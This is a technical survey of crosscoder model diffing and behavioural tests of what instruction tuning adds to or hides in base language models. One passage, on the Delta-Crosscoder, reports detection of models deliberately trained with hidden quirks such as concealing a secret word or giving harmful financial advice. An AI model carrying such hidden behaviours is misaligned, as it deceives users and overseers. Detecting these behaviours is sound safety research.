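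This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. If it used the length of both vectors joined together, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, the first example would give about 0.755 and 0.151, which preserves the true ratio. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI developer Anthropic, report that crosscoders with the joint penalty produce no exclusive features. Some tendency towards exclusive features is useful for revealing differences, but it means that a decoder vector of length zero doesn't show that the concept is absent.

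The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises when both models represent a concept in the same direction but use it on different tokens. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 10. An accurate dictionary would have a shared feature for the 80 tokens and one exclusive feature for each of the other groups. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with a chat-only feature active on 100 tokens and a base-only feature active on 90. If feature activations are 1 and decoder vectors have length 1, the total penalty is 190 in both cases, because a shared feature is penalised for both of its decoder vectors. The second solution also uses two features instead of three. An investigator would then mistake the chat-only feature for a new concept, although the base model uses that concept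 on 80 of the 100 tokens. Feature drift, where tuning changes only when a feature is active, can produce this error.

### Checking features against the base model

Minder and colleagues' test, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly tuned-only feature is present in the base model's activations. It takes the feature's chat decoder vector $d_j$ and finds the multiple of it that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token:

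$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j-y_i\big\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,(d_j\cdot y_i)}{\lVert d_j\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Computing this once with the base model's activations as targets and once with the chat model's gives the ratio

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations contain little of the feature's direction on tokens where the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means that they contain about as much of it as the chat model's do. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that the concept is present in the base model at full strength on 30% of those tokens or at 30% strength on all of them.

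Minder and colleagues tell the artefacts apart by computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and for its error. After complete shrinkage, the error ratio is high because the error contains the missing part of the base activation. After decoupling, the reconstruction ratio is high (0.8 in the example with 100 tokens) because other features have already reconstructed the concept in the base model. A feature passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

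These cut-offs allow for some overlap, since directions for different concepts are not fully independent. As a result, a feature can pass even when the base model contains a fair amount of its direction. For example, the feature for personal questions to the model has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, compared with 0.06 for the feature that is active after a refusal.

### From 3,176 features to 134

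Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version, using both web and chat text. Besides the L1 version, they trained one with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values of

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

and sets all other feature values to zero. This limits the number of active features without pushing decoder vectors towards zero, so the concept with strengths of 1 and 0.2 would keep those lengths. It also discourages decoupling, because three accurate features use 110 activations in the example and two misleading ones use 190.

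The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 tuned-only features, 1,437 base-only features and 53,569 shared ones. With BatchTopK, the numbers were 134, 5 and 62,373. The same comparison on other pairs gave these results, where "false" means a ratio above 0.6:

| Pair of models | Tuned-only with L1 | False | Tuned-only with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruct | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
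| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and instruct | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B instruct, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

Only the first three pairs compare a base model with an assistant, and they measure the whole of post-training, not instruction tuning alone.

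The change from base to chat model is gradual, and the number of tuned-only features depends on the cutoff the investigator chooses, so 134 isn't a count of new concepts either. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest scores, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, and 979 had both below 0.4. The feature for harmful requests isn't among the 301, because its reconstruction ratio is 0.22. The highest score of any feature was 0.953, so even that feature's base decoder vector was about 9% as long as its chat vector.

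The size of the weight change doesn't predict the number of tuned-only features. By Wang's measure, post-training moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B about three times as far as those of Gemma 2 2B, yet the Llama pair had far fewer of them. One reason could be that Minder and colleagues replaced several of Llama's template tokens with ordinary text, and many of Gemma's tuned-only features are active on template tokens.

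BatchTopK is also biased, toward shared features. A shared feature that lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a tuned-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting features separately for each model. This produced more tuned-only features, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling, so the number that passed the test didn't rise. The zeros in the last two rows could therefore mean that the extra training created no new concepts, or that the new ones were too weak or rare to be selected.

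### The chat-specific concepts

Many of the 134 features have a clear meaning, and nearly all of the published examples concern how an assistant should respond to a request. One is active on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", so it seems to mark requests for information that the model can't access. Another peaks at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false claims by the user, jokes, missing information, or requests to rewrite or summarise a text. Another responds strongly to a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, weakly if the recipe should be very short, and not at all if it should be a single sentence.

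Several features respond to different causes of refusal. One is active on a question about building a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another is active on the remark but not the question. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each feature on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" The first feature made the model say that it couldn't provide instructions, and the second made it warn about stereotypes, though both times it went on to explain how to make cheese. This supports the view that refusal involves more than one direction. A single difference of means between harmful and harmless requests would have mixed these two features.

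### What the features change in the output

To test the features' effect, Minder and colleagues gave the later layers of the chat model a base activation with some features added:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They then used KL divergence to measure how much the resulting next-token probabilities differed from those of the intact chat model, on 512 conversations whose responses the chat model had written. The divergence was more than three times as high near the start of the response as over the whole response.

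Replacing every feature's base contribution with its chat contribution removed 78% of the divergence on the second to tenth response tokens and 59% over full responses. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture about the same amount of the difference between the models but divide it differently among their features.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm identified influential features. Of the 3,176 features with the highest scores, adding the top half removed 50% of the early divergence, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, but ranking the features by latent scaling identified the influential ones.

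The top half contains 1,588 features, of which at most 134 are tuned-only. The test therefore shows that features with a much longer chat vector matter for the output, but it doesn't isolate the ones that look entirely new. The crosscoder also misses some important information. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error brought full responses slightly closer to the chat model than exchanging all the features did, so the dictionary may be missing some chat-specific concepts.

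### The role of template tokens

About 40% of the tuned-only features in Gemma are active mainly on the chat template's tokens. Minder and colleagues used the full chat activation on these tokens and the base activation everywhere else. This reduced the divergence about as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. Much of what the chat model does differently therefore depends on what it computes at a few template tokens before the response starts.

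The base model has probably had little or no training on the chat template's markers, which complicates the search for new concepts. At the end of the user's turn, the chat model can store a summary such as "this is a request for a short answer". The base model may store the same information at another token, or may detect the request only in a format it was trained on. The crosscoder compares the models token by token, so it could class the summary as tuned-only in either case. Comparing the models on plain dialogues as well, where ordinary names mark the speakers, would show which of these features depend on the template.

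Kissane and colleagues independently trained an L1 crosscoder on the same pair of models, without the template. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6%) were tuned-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 version. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary both contributed to the difference.

### Reserving features for one model

Shared features usually displace exclusive ones when a dictionary has limited space, so some newer designs reserve part of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features in their L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated concepts. In a toy model, exclusive features became more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. They attribute this to competition for space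 in the dictionary. They therefore designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and gave them a lower sparsity penalty, so that these features would represent what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single meaning. For a small Claude base model and its fine-tuned version, these meanings mostly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves some features for each model. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of features for model A, one for model B and one for both. It fixes model B's decoder vectors at zero for model A's features, and vice versa. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also produced more false positives,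 including shared concepts and features that matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested two pairs of real models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then steered one model with a feature and the other with the mapped version. Another language model judged how similar the effects were. Features from the sets reserved for one model more often had an effect that didn't carry over to the other. The reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

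These are all post-trained models with separate histories, so the results don't show what instruction tuning adds to a base model. Applying the design to a base model and its instruction-tuned version would raise another problem, because the investigator decides in advance how many features to reserve, and training will tend to fill them even if tuning created no new concepts. Anthropic warns that the method has limits and that one comparison can turn up thousands of unique features.

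The Delta-Crosscoder, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, targets narrow fine-tuning, where the change in activations is too small to affect the usual loss much. It adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations,

$$\Big\lVert(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}})-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ contains the 80% of features not designated as shared. Only these features can account for the difference. Part of the training text consists of responses from each model to general prompts, which brings out differences without requiring the original fine-tuning data.

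Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models, each trained to have a specific quirk, such as believing a false fact about baking, hiding a secret word or giving harmful financial advice. In all ten, at least one of the three highest-ranked features could be used to steer the behaviour. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder on about four. This supports the suspicion that a plain crosscoder can fail to find any tuned-only features even when some exist.

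Most of these models started from an instruct model and learned one narrow thing, so the success doesn't establish how the method would perform on broad instruction tuning, which changes many behaviours at once. To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all the non-shared features had nearly equal decoder lengths. A copy with a random weight change or some additional pre-training would be a harder test, because two identical models have no difference to explain.

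### New concepts or old ones with a new use

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mainly strengthens and redirects what a model learned in pre-training. Minder and colleagues call this a hypothesis without conclusive evidence. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

To tell whether tuning created a concept or reused an old one, researchers can test the concept's direction in the base model. If the concept is old, some text should activate the direction, even if chat prompts don't, and steering with it should have a related effect. Neither should happen if tuning created the concept.

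A low latent-scaling ratio fits both predictions, because the test only counts tokens on which the crosscoder's feature is active. Suppose the base model uses a direction for unavailable information when a journalist writes that a figure couldn't be confirmed, and the chat model uses the same direction when a user asks for today's gold price. The tuned-only feature would be active on the question but not on the news story, so the test would miss the base model's use of the direction. Successful steering of the chat model also fits both predictions, since the direction should work there regardless of its origin.

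In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a tuned-only and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different inputs, as expected if tuning reuses existing concepts. The pairs account for only about 3% of the 3,176 tuned-only features, but a search for pairs would miss cases where decoupling splits a concept among several features.

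In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no tuned-only feature had such a counterpart among the base-only and shared features. This is some evidence that tuning created new features, or at least that it did not take over whole existing features unchanged. Tuning may still have built the new directions by combining old ones, and the dictionary may lack features for rare base concepts.

Such a combination can look old or new depending on the dictionary. For example, a base model might have a direction $u$ for harmful requests and a direction $v$ for refusing, which both have length 1, are at right angles and seldom occur together. If every harmful request activates both after tuning, the chat model's activation contains $u+v$ where the base model's contains $u$.

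| Dictionary | Likely record of the change | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the base model | Old features for $u$ and $v$, now active together | Reuse |
| Trained on the chat model | One feature for $u+v$, with a cosine of 0.71 to each old direction | A new concept |
| L1 crosscoder | A base-only $u$ and a tuned-only $u+v$, or one feature with both vectors, at the same penalty | Either |
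| BatchTopK crosscoder | One feature with decoder vectors $u$ and $u+v$ and a score of 0.65 | A changed concept |

The change in the model is the same in every row. It may be best described as a new link between old concepts, so both "new" and "reused" are too coarse as labels. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a toy setup with two models that had the same concepts but used them on different occasions. The crosscoder represented concepts that were seldom active in both models at once as features exclusive to one model or the other, in equal numbers.

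Features shared by both models may also be worth examining. In the BatchTopK row, only 61% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, and the remaining 24,000 or so differed more in direction. Some of these differences may be noise in rarely active features, and Minder and colleagues left the shared group largely unexplored. But if tuning mostly changes how concepts are linked, much of its effect could be in these shared features.

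Kassem and colleagues come closest to testing the predictions about steering. Adding the recovered directions to the original model, which had not had the narrow training, often produced the trained behaviour, including harmful advice, so they conclude that the ability was already present but inactive. This supports reuse fairly well for misaligned behaviour, but is less convincing for the false fact about baking. After steering, the original model agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but the question already contained that claim, so the direction may only have made the model more likely to agree. The direction from a model trained to prefer cats made the original model talk about animals in general, which suggests that part of the preference was new.

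*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature absent from pre-training while leaving the old features intact. Whether instruction tuning does this in a large transformer has to be tested empirically.

Tuning probably did not create the concepts published for Gemma from nothing. A base model already needs to distinguish a request for a summary from a request for a critique to predict the text that follows, and jokes, false claims and refusals are all common in ordinary writing. Tuning more plausibly added a direction at the end of the user's turn that combines such information into the kind of reply that is due. Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model. A direct test would be to steer the base model with the same 134 vectors in plain dialogues and compare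 the effects with those of random vectors of equal length. Another would be to search a wide range of ordinary text for passages where the base model's activations point strongly along the 134 vectors.

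## Telling added abilities from exposed and lost ones

When an instruct model succeeds at a task that its base model fails, tuning may have taught it a new ability or made an existing one easier to elicit. When the instruct model does worse, tuning may have damaged an ability or just made the model use it less. Finding a feature that a crosscoder identifies only in the tuned model doesn't show that an ability is new, because the feature can trigger an ability the base model already had.

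Behavioural tests address the question more directly. Researchers can prompt the base model with examples, tune it on deliberately deficient data, briefly retrain the tuned model on pre-training text, or apply only part of the weight change from tuning.

### Prompting the base model with examples

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may continue with another request. If three answered requests come first, it may write the recipe instead, because an answer is now the most likely continuation. If the prompt works, the base model could already do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence that it couldn't, because a different prompt might have worked.

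The examples can also teach the task. A base model that sorts reviews correctly after ten labelled reviews may have learned the labels from the prompt. Using examples from unrelated tasks controls for this. For instance, a model that can answer a chemistry question after seeing three answered cooking questions can't have learned the chemistry from them.

According to the exposure hypothesis, instruction tuning mostly brings out abilities that the model learned in pre-training. Two studies that Hewitt and colleagues build on made this hypothesis popular. LIMA (2023) got strong results from about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, too few to cover every kind of instruction. Lin and colleagues (2024) used a careful prompt and a few examples to get a base model to follow instructions. They also found that a base model would have chosen the same token at 77.7% of positions in a good response, and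 that most of the differences were in stylistic words.

The 77.7% agreement is limited evidence. The base model's most likely token still differs from the good response about once every 4.5 tokens, and it matches that often only because the good response so far is already in its context. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves, when the other 5% could be very hard to find. The figure also counts only the most likely token, so it misses changes in confidence, and two models can choose the same token through different internal computations.

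### Tuning on deficient data

If a model shows an ability after training on data that couldn't have taught it, the model probably had that ability already. Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of the training signal and compared the resulting models with one that had ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. A judge model picked the better of two answers, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate means equal quality.

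Researchers first replaced every instruction in the training data with an empty string, so the model saw good responses but not the instructions they answered. After this training, Llama-2-7B still won 43.3% of comparisons, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model, and OLMo-7B won 43.7%, compared with 4.7%. Some responses start by rephrasing the instruction, which could have taught the model how instructions map to responses, but removing the rephrasing hardly changed OLMo's result.

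Hewitt and colleagues conclude that base models already have a mapping from instructions to responses. As further evidence, they measured how often a model gives the right response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The base Llama model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. But a model could pass this test by matching topics, since a response about tiramisu is likely to follow any text about tiramisu. Ranking a tiramisu recipe above a history of tiramisu when the user has asked for the recipe would be harder.

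They also tuned models on a single kind of task and tested them on general instructions:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems can explain in prose how the US states got their names. The mathematics model kept its training style on questions that resembled its training data. On most others it answered normally, except that it ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in that dataset does. The chess models answered nearly everything with a chess game, which shows that not all fine-tuning produces instruction following.

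In the most extreme version, Hewitt and colleagues left the weights alone and multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a handwritten set of rules:

$$p(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x).$$

One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer, another penalises tokens already used, and a third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The third rule makes "I" and "We" less likely, for example, because base models often start mistaken refusals with them. Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule reduced this to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

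This is strong evidence that a base model can give passable answers without any change to its weights, although the model with the rules still lost about three comparisons in four. The result doesn't show that tuning works by changing the same few probabilities.

Damaging the instructions is a gentler version of the same test. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, removed common function words from some instructions and shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words in others. Llama-3.1-8B tuned only on damaged instructions scored 66.0 on the general knowledge test MMLU and 66.2 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 65.8 and 63.0 when tuned on clean ones. But the untuned model already scored 65.8 and 64.5, so these benchmarks hardly measure what tuning adds and can't show that the wording of instructions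 is unimportant for learning to follow them.

### Training on wrong answers

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, applied the exposure hypothesis to factual knowledge. They used few-shot prompts to see how four base models answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, then built three kinds of training set. The harmonious set has questions the base model answers correctly. The incompatible set has questions it gets wrong, paired with the right answers. The self-aligning set pairs those same questions with the model's own wrong answers.

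Training on the harmonious set gave the best results. On held-out questions from the same source, it beat the incompatible set by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Even the self-aligning set, in which every answer is wrong, beat the incompatible set by 5.3 points on these questions and 7.0 points on questions from other fields. Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning aligns instructions with knowledge the model already has, and that trying to add facts this way can do harm.

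The choice of questions allows another explanation. The model's first choice is wrong in every example of the incompatible set, so training can reduce the loss by teaching the model to avoid its first choice. That habit would lower its accuracy on questions it used to answer correctly. After incompatible training on history, Mistral-7B scored 29% on MMLU's history questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 50% after self-aligning training. An experiment could separate the two explanations by mixing unknown facts into a larger set of known ones, so that the model's first choice is usually right.

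The data could also harm the model by rewarding guesses about facts it hasn't learned. When Ren and colleagues added the needed facts to each incompatible question, the average score rose from 35.6 to 42.8. The gain supports their advice not to force new facts into a model through instruction tuning, but with the facts supplied, the model can also fit the data without learning to avoid the first choice.

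One study found that tuned models generally did better when their answers stayed closer to the base model's. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was about 0.8 after controlling for the base model's own score. For LLaMA-2-7B, it was between 0.19 and 0.27 and not statistically significant. Some correlation is expected, because damage that scrambles a fairly good model's answers reduces both its accuracy and its agreement with the base model. The study also measured only answers, so a tuned model could reach the same answer through changed computations.

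### The case against pure exposure

The exposure hypothesis claims that the base model already has the abilities that a tuned model displays, and that tuning therefore changes only style and format. These two claims need different evidence, and the first can be true even if the second is false.

Hewitt and colleagues support the first claim for basic instruction following, but they compared response-only training with a model tuned on the 1,030 examples in LIMA. They note that better-performing datasets can be much larger and contain reasoning chains and other behaviour thought to be rare in pre-training text. The response-only model's 43% win rate against the LIMA model therefore doesn't show that response-only training could match a current instruct model.

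Studies that vary the training data provide evidence against the second claim. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with supporting text attend more to supplied text and rely less on knowledge stored in their weights. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found a similar trade-off in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with more context improved accuracy when the test supplied helpful context, but generally reduced it when the context was missing or misleading. Tuning thus affects more than style, because it changes which source of information a model uses.

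Neither result rules out that the base model could already use both sources. Together with the crosscoder evidence for features that appear only after tuning, the results suggest that tuning can reorganise how a model uses existing abilities. To show that tuning added an ability, a study would also need evidence that the base model still fails after a serious search for good prompts, and that deficient tuning data can't produce the ability.

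### Hidden or forgotten

The same problem arises when a tuned model does worse than its base. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) took models from different points in instruction tuning and retrained them on text similar to their pre-training data. Models from an early stage recovered their original performance. They had moved away from the format of pre-training text but kept their knowledge, so the researchers call their decline pseudo forgetting. Models from a later stage did not fully recover, and the researchers call their decline actual forgetting.

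Retraining can also teach a model what it has forgotten, so the retraining text should not contain the tested facts. A useful control is a model that never knew them. If the tuned model improves faster than this control, it must have kept something useful. If it doesn't recover, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) included such controls and also looked inside the models. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on several artificial string tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one experiment, 99.9% of the counting examples in pre-training were about the letter "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count the "b"s in strings that had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could count the "a"s as before and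 add one. They call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

After the researchers fine-tuned the model with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count "a"s and made it worse at the new task. Linear probes could also still recover the number of "a"s from the model's activations, though they found less of this information when the learning rate was higher. These results are much better evidence about the model's internals than its answers alone. But the researchers designed the training data so that a wrapper would work, and real instruction data may not allow that shortcut.

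They then trained the models to count "a"s again. Models whose pre-training had included plenty of "b" counting relearned the task within 100 to 1,000 steps. The models with the wrapper took about 3,000 steps. The control, which was pre-trained to count "b"s, took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. The old ability clearly helped, but it helped least in the models that best fit the wrapper account.

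Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists and then trained them to use twists again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned model used twists in 12% of its stories, the same as a control that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining, it used them in 56% or 44%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control.

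Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories. The difference between 56% and 31% would then be nine stories versus five, which could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it took only 30 to 300 steps to fall to a level that the controls never reached.

### Applying part of the weight change

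Retraining changes the weights again, which makes it hard to say what was there before. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, used a method that needs no training. They applied a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the base and instruct weights:

$$W_\lambda=W_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\Delta W,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the base model and at $\lambda=1$ the instruct model. They tried nine evenly spaced values on 18 pairs of models and measured few-shot performance on 21 language tasks, such as classification and finding answers in a text. They also measured the win rate on open-ended questions against a version of GPT-4. These are six of the pairs, with the change in win rate given relative to the full instruct model:

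| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | $\lambda$ | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.81 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.58 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −9.95 |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

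In 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture beat both the base and the instruct model on the few-shot tasks. The researchers chose the best $\lambda$ on the same benchmark they used to report the gain, so gains of a few tenths of a point may be luck, though the 2.5-point gain for Llama-3 8B is less likely to be.

Llama-3 8B's few-shot scores before and after post-training are similar, but they could conceal large opposite effects. For example, if the score follows $S(\lambda)=S_0+a\lambda-b\lambda^2$, the three values in the table give $a=11.1$ and $b=12.2$. Post-training would then have brought a gain of 11 points and a loss of 12, with the loss growing faster as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A parabola fits any three points, so this fit isn't evidence that these effects occurred.

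İrsoy and colleagues suggest that instruct models may have forgotten some knowledge or become too talkative for tasks that need short, exact answers. Either could explain the gain from a smaller $\lambda$. Looking separately at the many tasks they scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options would help distinguish the two, because a talkative style matters less there. If the gain persisted on those tasks, weakened knowledge or poorer use of the examples would become more likely.

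How much instruction following declines also depends on the mixture. For Llama-2 70B, a $\lambda$ of 0.625 improved few-shot performance by 5.9% relative to the instruct model while reducing the win rate by at most 1% in relative terms. However, a mixture with $\lambda=0.5$ contains half of every change from every stage, including preference training. Such mixtures don't match any real stage of training, so they can't be used to identify which stage caused a loss.

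### Reliance on supplied text

A model can keep both its stored knowledge and its ability to read a text but change how much it relies on each. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on several general datasets and tested them during tuning on texts that contradicted facts in their weights. The models' reliance on the text rose at first and then fell, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

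Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why the model relied less on the text it was given. Reliance still fell when they removed all overlap between the facts in the training and test data, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. It also fell when they trained only on examples that came with a text, so examples without one weren't the only cause.

They trace the decline to examples whose text repeats facts the model has already learned. If a training example asks for the capital of France and supplies a passage that names Paris, the model can answer from the passage or from memory. Early in training, examples that can only be answered from their text have a high loss and push the model's attention towards the text. Once the model answers those well, it can further reduce the loss on examples like the Paris one by relying on memory, and its attention moves away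 from the text.

Adding training examples whose text contradicts known facts helped only on similar tasks. Training only the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to improved its reliance on context in some tasks but could reduce benchmark scores. These experiments connect the behaviour to attention but don't identify which components changed.

*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models became worse at using text supplied in the prompt when given the chat template. The 2024 version reports that few instructions in three common datasets depend on supplied text, and that marking those instructions during training improved performance on such tasks. If a marker or a change of format restores the ability, tuning can't have erased it.

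Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared how base and instruct models respond to false claims in a prompt. The terse prompt stated the claim in one sentence, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The longer prompt presented the same claim in a short passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
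|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more sceptical of terse claims and that the effect nearly disappears for coherent passages. Part of that disappearance is a ceiling effect. Tuning multiplied Llama's odds of not following the claim by 5.8 in the terse version and by 2.8 in the passage version. Qwen went from following every passage to following about seven in eight.

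They also describe rejecting an unsupported false claim as the well-calibrated response. But the model can't always tell a true update from a false claim. If a company has moved its headquarters since pre-training, a user who mentions the new city in one sentence contradicts what the model learned, just as a false claim would.

Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by their influence on the choice between the supplied and the remembered answer. The top ten heads in the base and instruct models overlapped by 0.67 to 0.82 (shared heads divided by all heads in either list). Suppressing five heads that favour the supplied text made the base models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, whereas suppressing random heads had almost no effect. The heads therefore affect which answer the base models give, and tuning mostly kept them in place.

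The evidence that tuning reweighted these heads towards memory is weaker. On a scale from −1 for pure memory heads to +1 for pure context heads, the average head moved by only −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. Yet all three models became far less likely to follow the terse claims. This change in behavior could come from other components, such as the feed-forward networks. Patching the base model's outputs for these heads into the instruct model would show how much of it is due to the heads.

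### How models respond to repeated words

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) measure a kind of change that ordinary benchmarks miss. They asked 15 models to classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items in between, and the model's earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Priming is the increase in the log-odds of the correct answer from a noun's first appearance to a later one.

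All seven base models showed strong priming by the fourth appearance, with values from 5.04 to 6.89, and the number of items between appearances made no difference. A value of 6.89 means the odds of the correct answer rose almost a thousandfold. Priming was weaker in the instruct models and usually faded as the number of items between appearances grew. In two instruct models, repetition made the correct answer less likely. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference between base and instruct models increased with model size.

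Ren and Wang borrow terms from psychology, calling the base models' processing automatic and the instruct models' processing controlled. The base result can be described more simply as copying, because a model whose prompt already shows "tiger" followed by "living" can repeat that answer when "tiger" comes up again. When they replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the effect, and in seven of the eight instruct models the effect became negative.

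Plain copying was less useful in a second task, where the models had to complete different sentences that shared a possible answer, such as "fight". Priming was again weaker in the instruct models, at 0.61 to 1.85 against 2.11 to 4.12 in the base models. Ren and Wang acknowledge that training may simply have made the instruct models avoid repetition. This is plausible because penalising repeated tokens was one of the three rules that helped a base model follow instructions in Hewitt and colleagues' work.

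Ren and Wang also removed the ten attention heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted priming. In the Llama 3 base model, this reduced priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while removing random heads left it at 6.12. The base model's priming therefore depends on the selected heads. In the instruct version, removing the selected heads reduced priming only from 2.05 to 1.97. This would show that tuning bypassed those heads only if the researchers had removed the same heads from both models. Attention to earlier appearances barely predicted priming in the instruct models, so ranking the heads separately in those models would have been close to choosing them at random.

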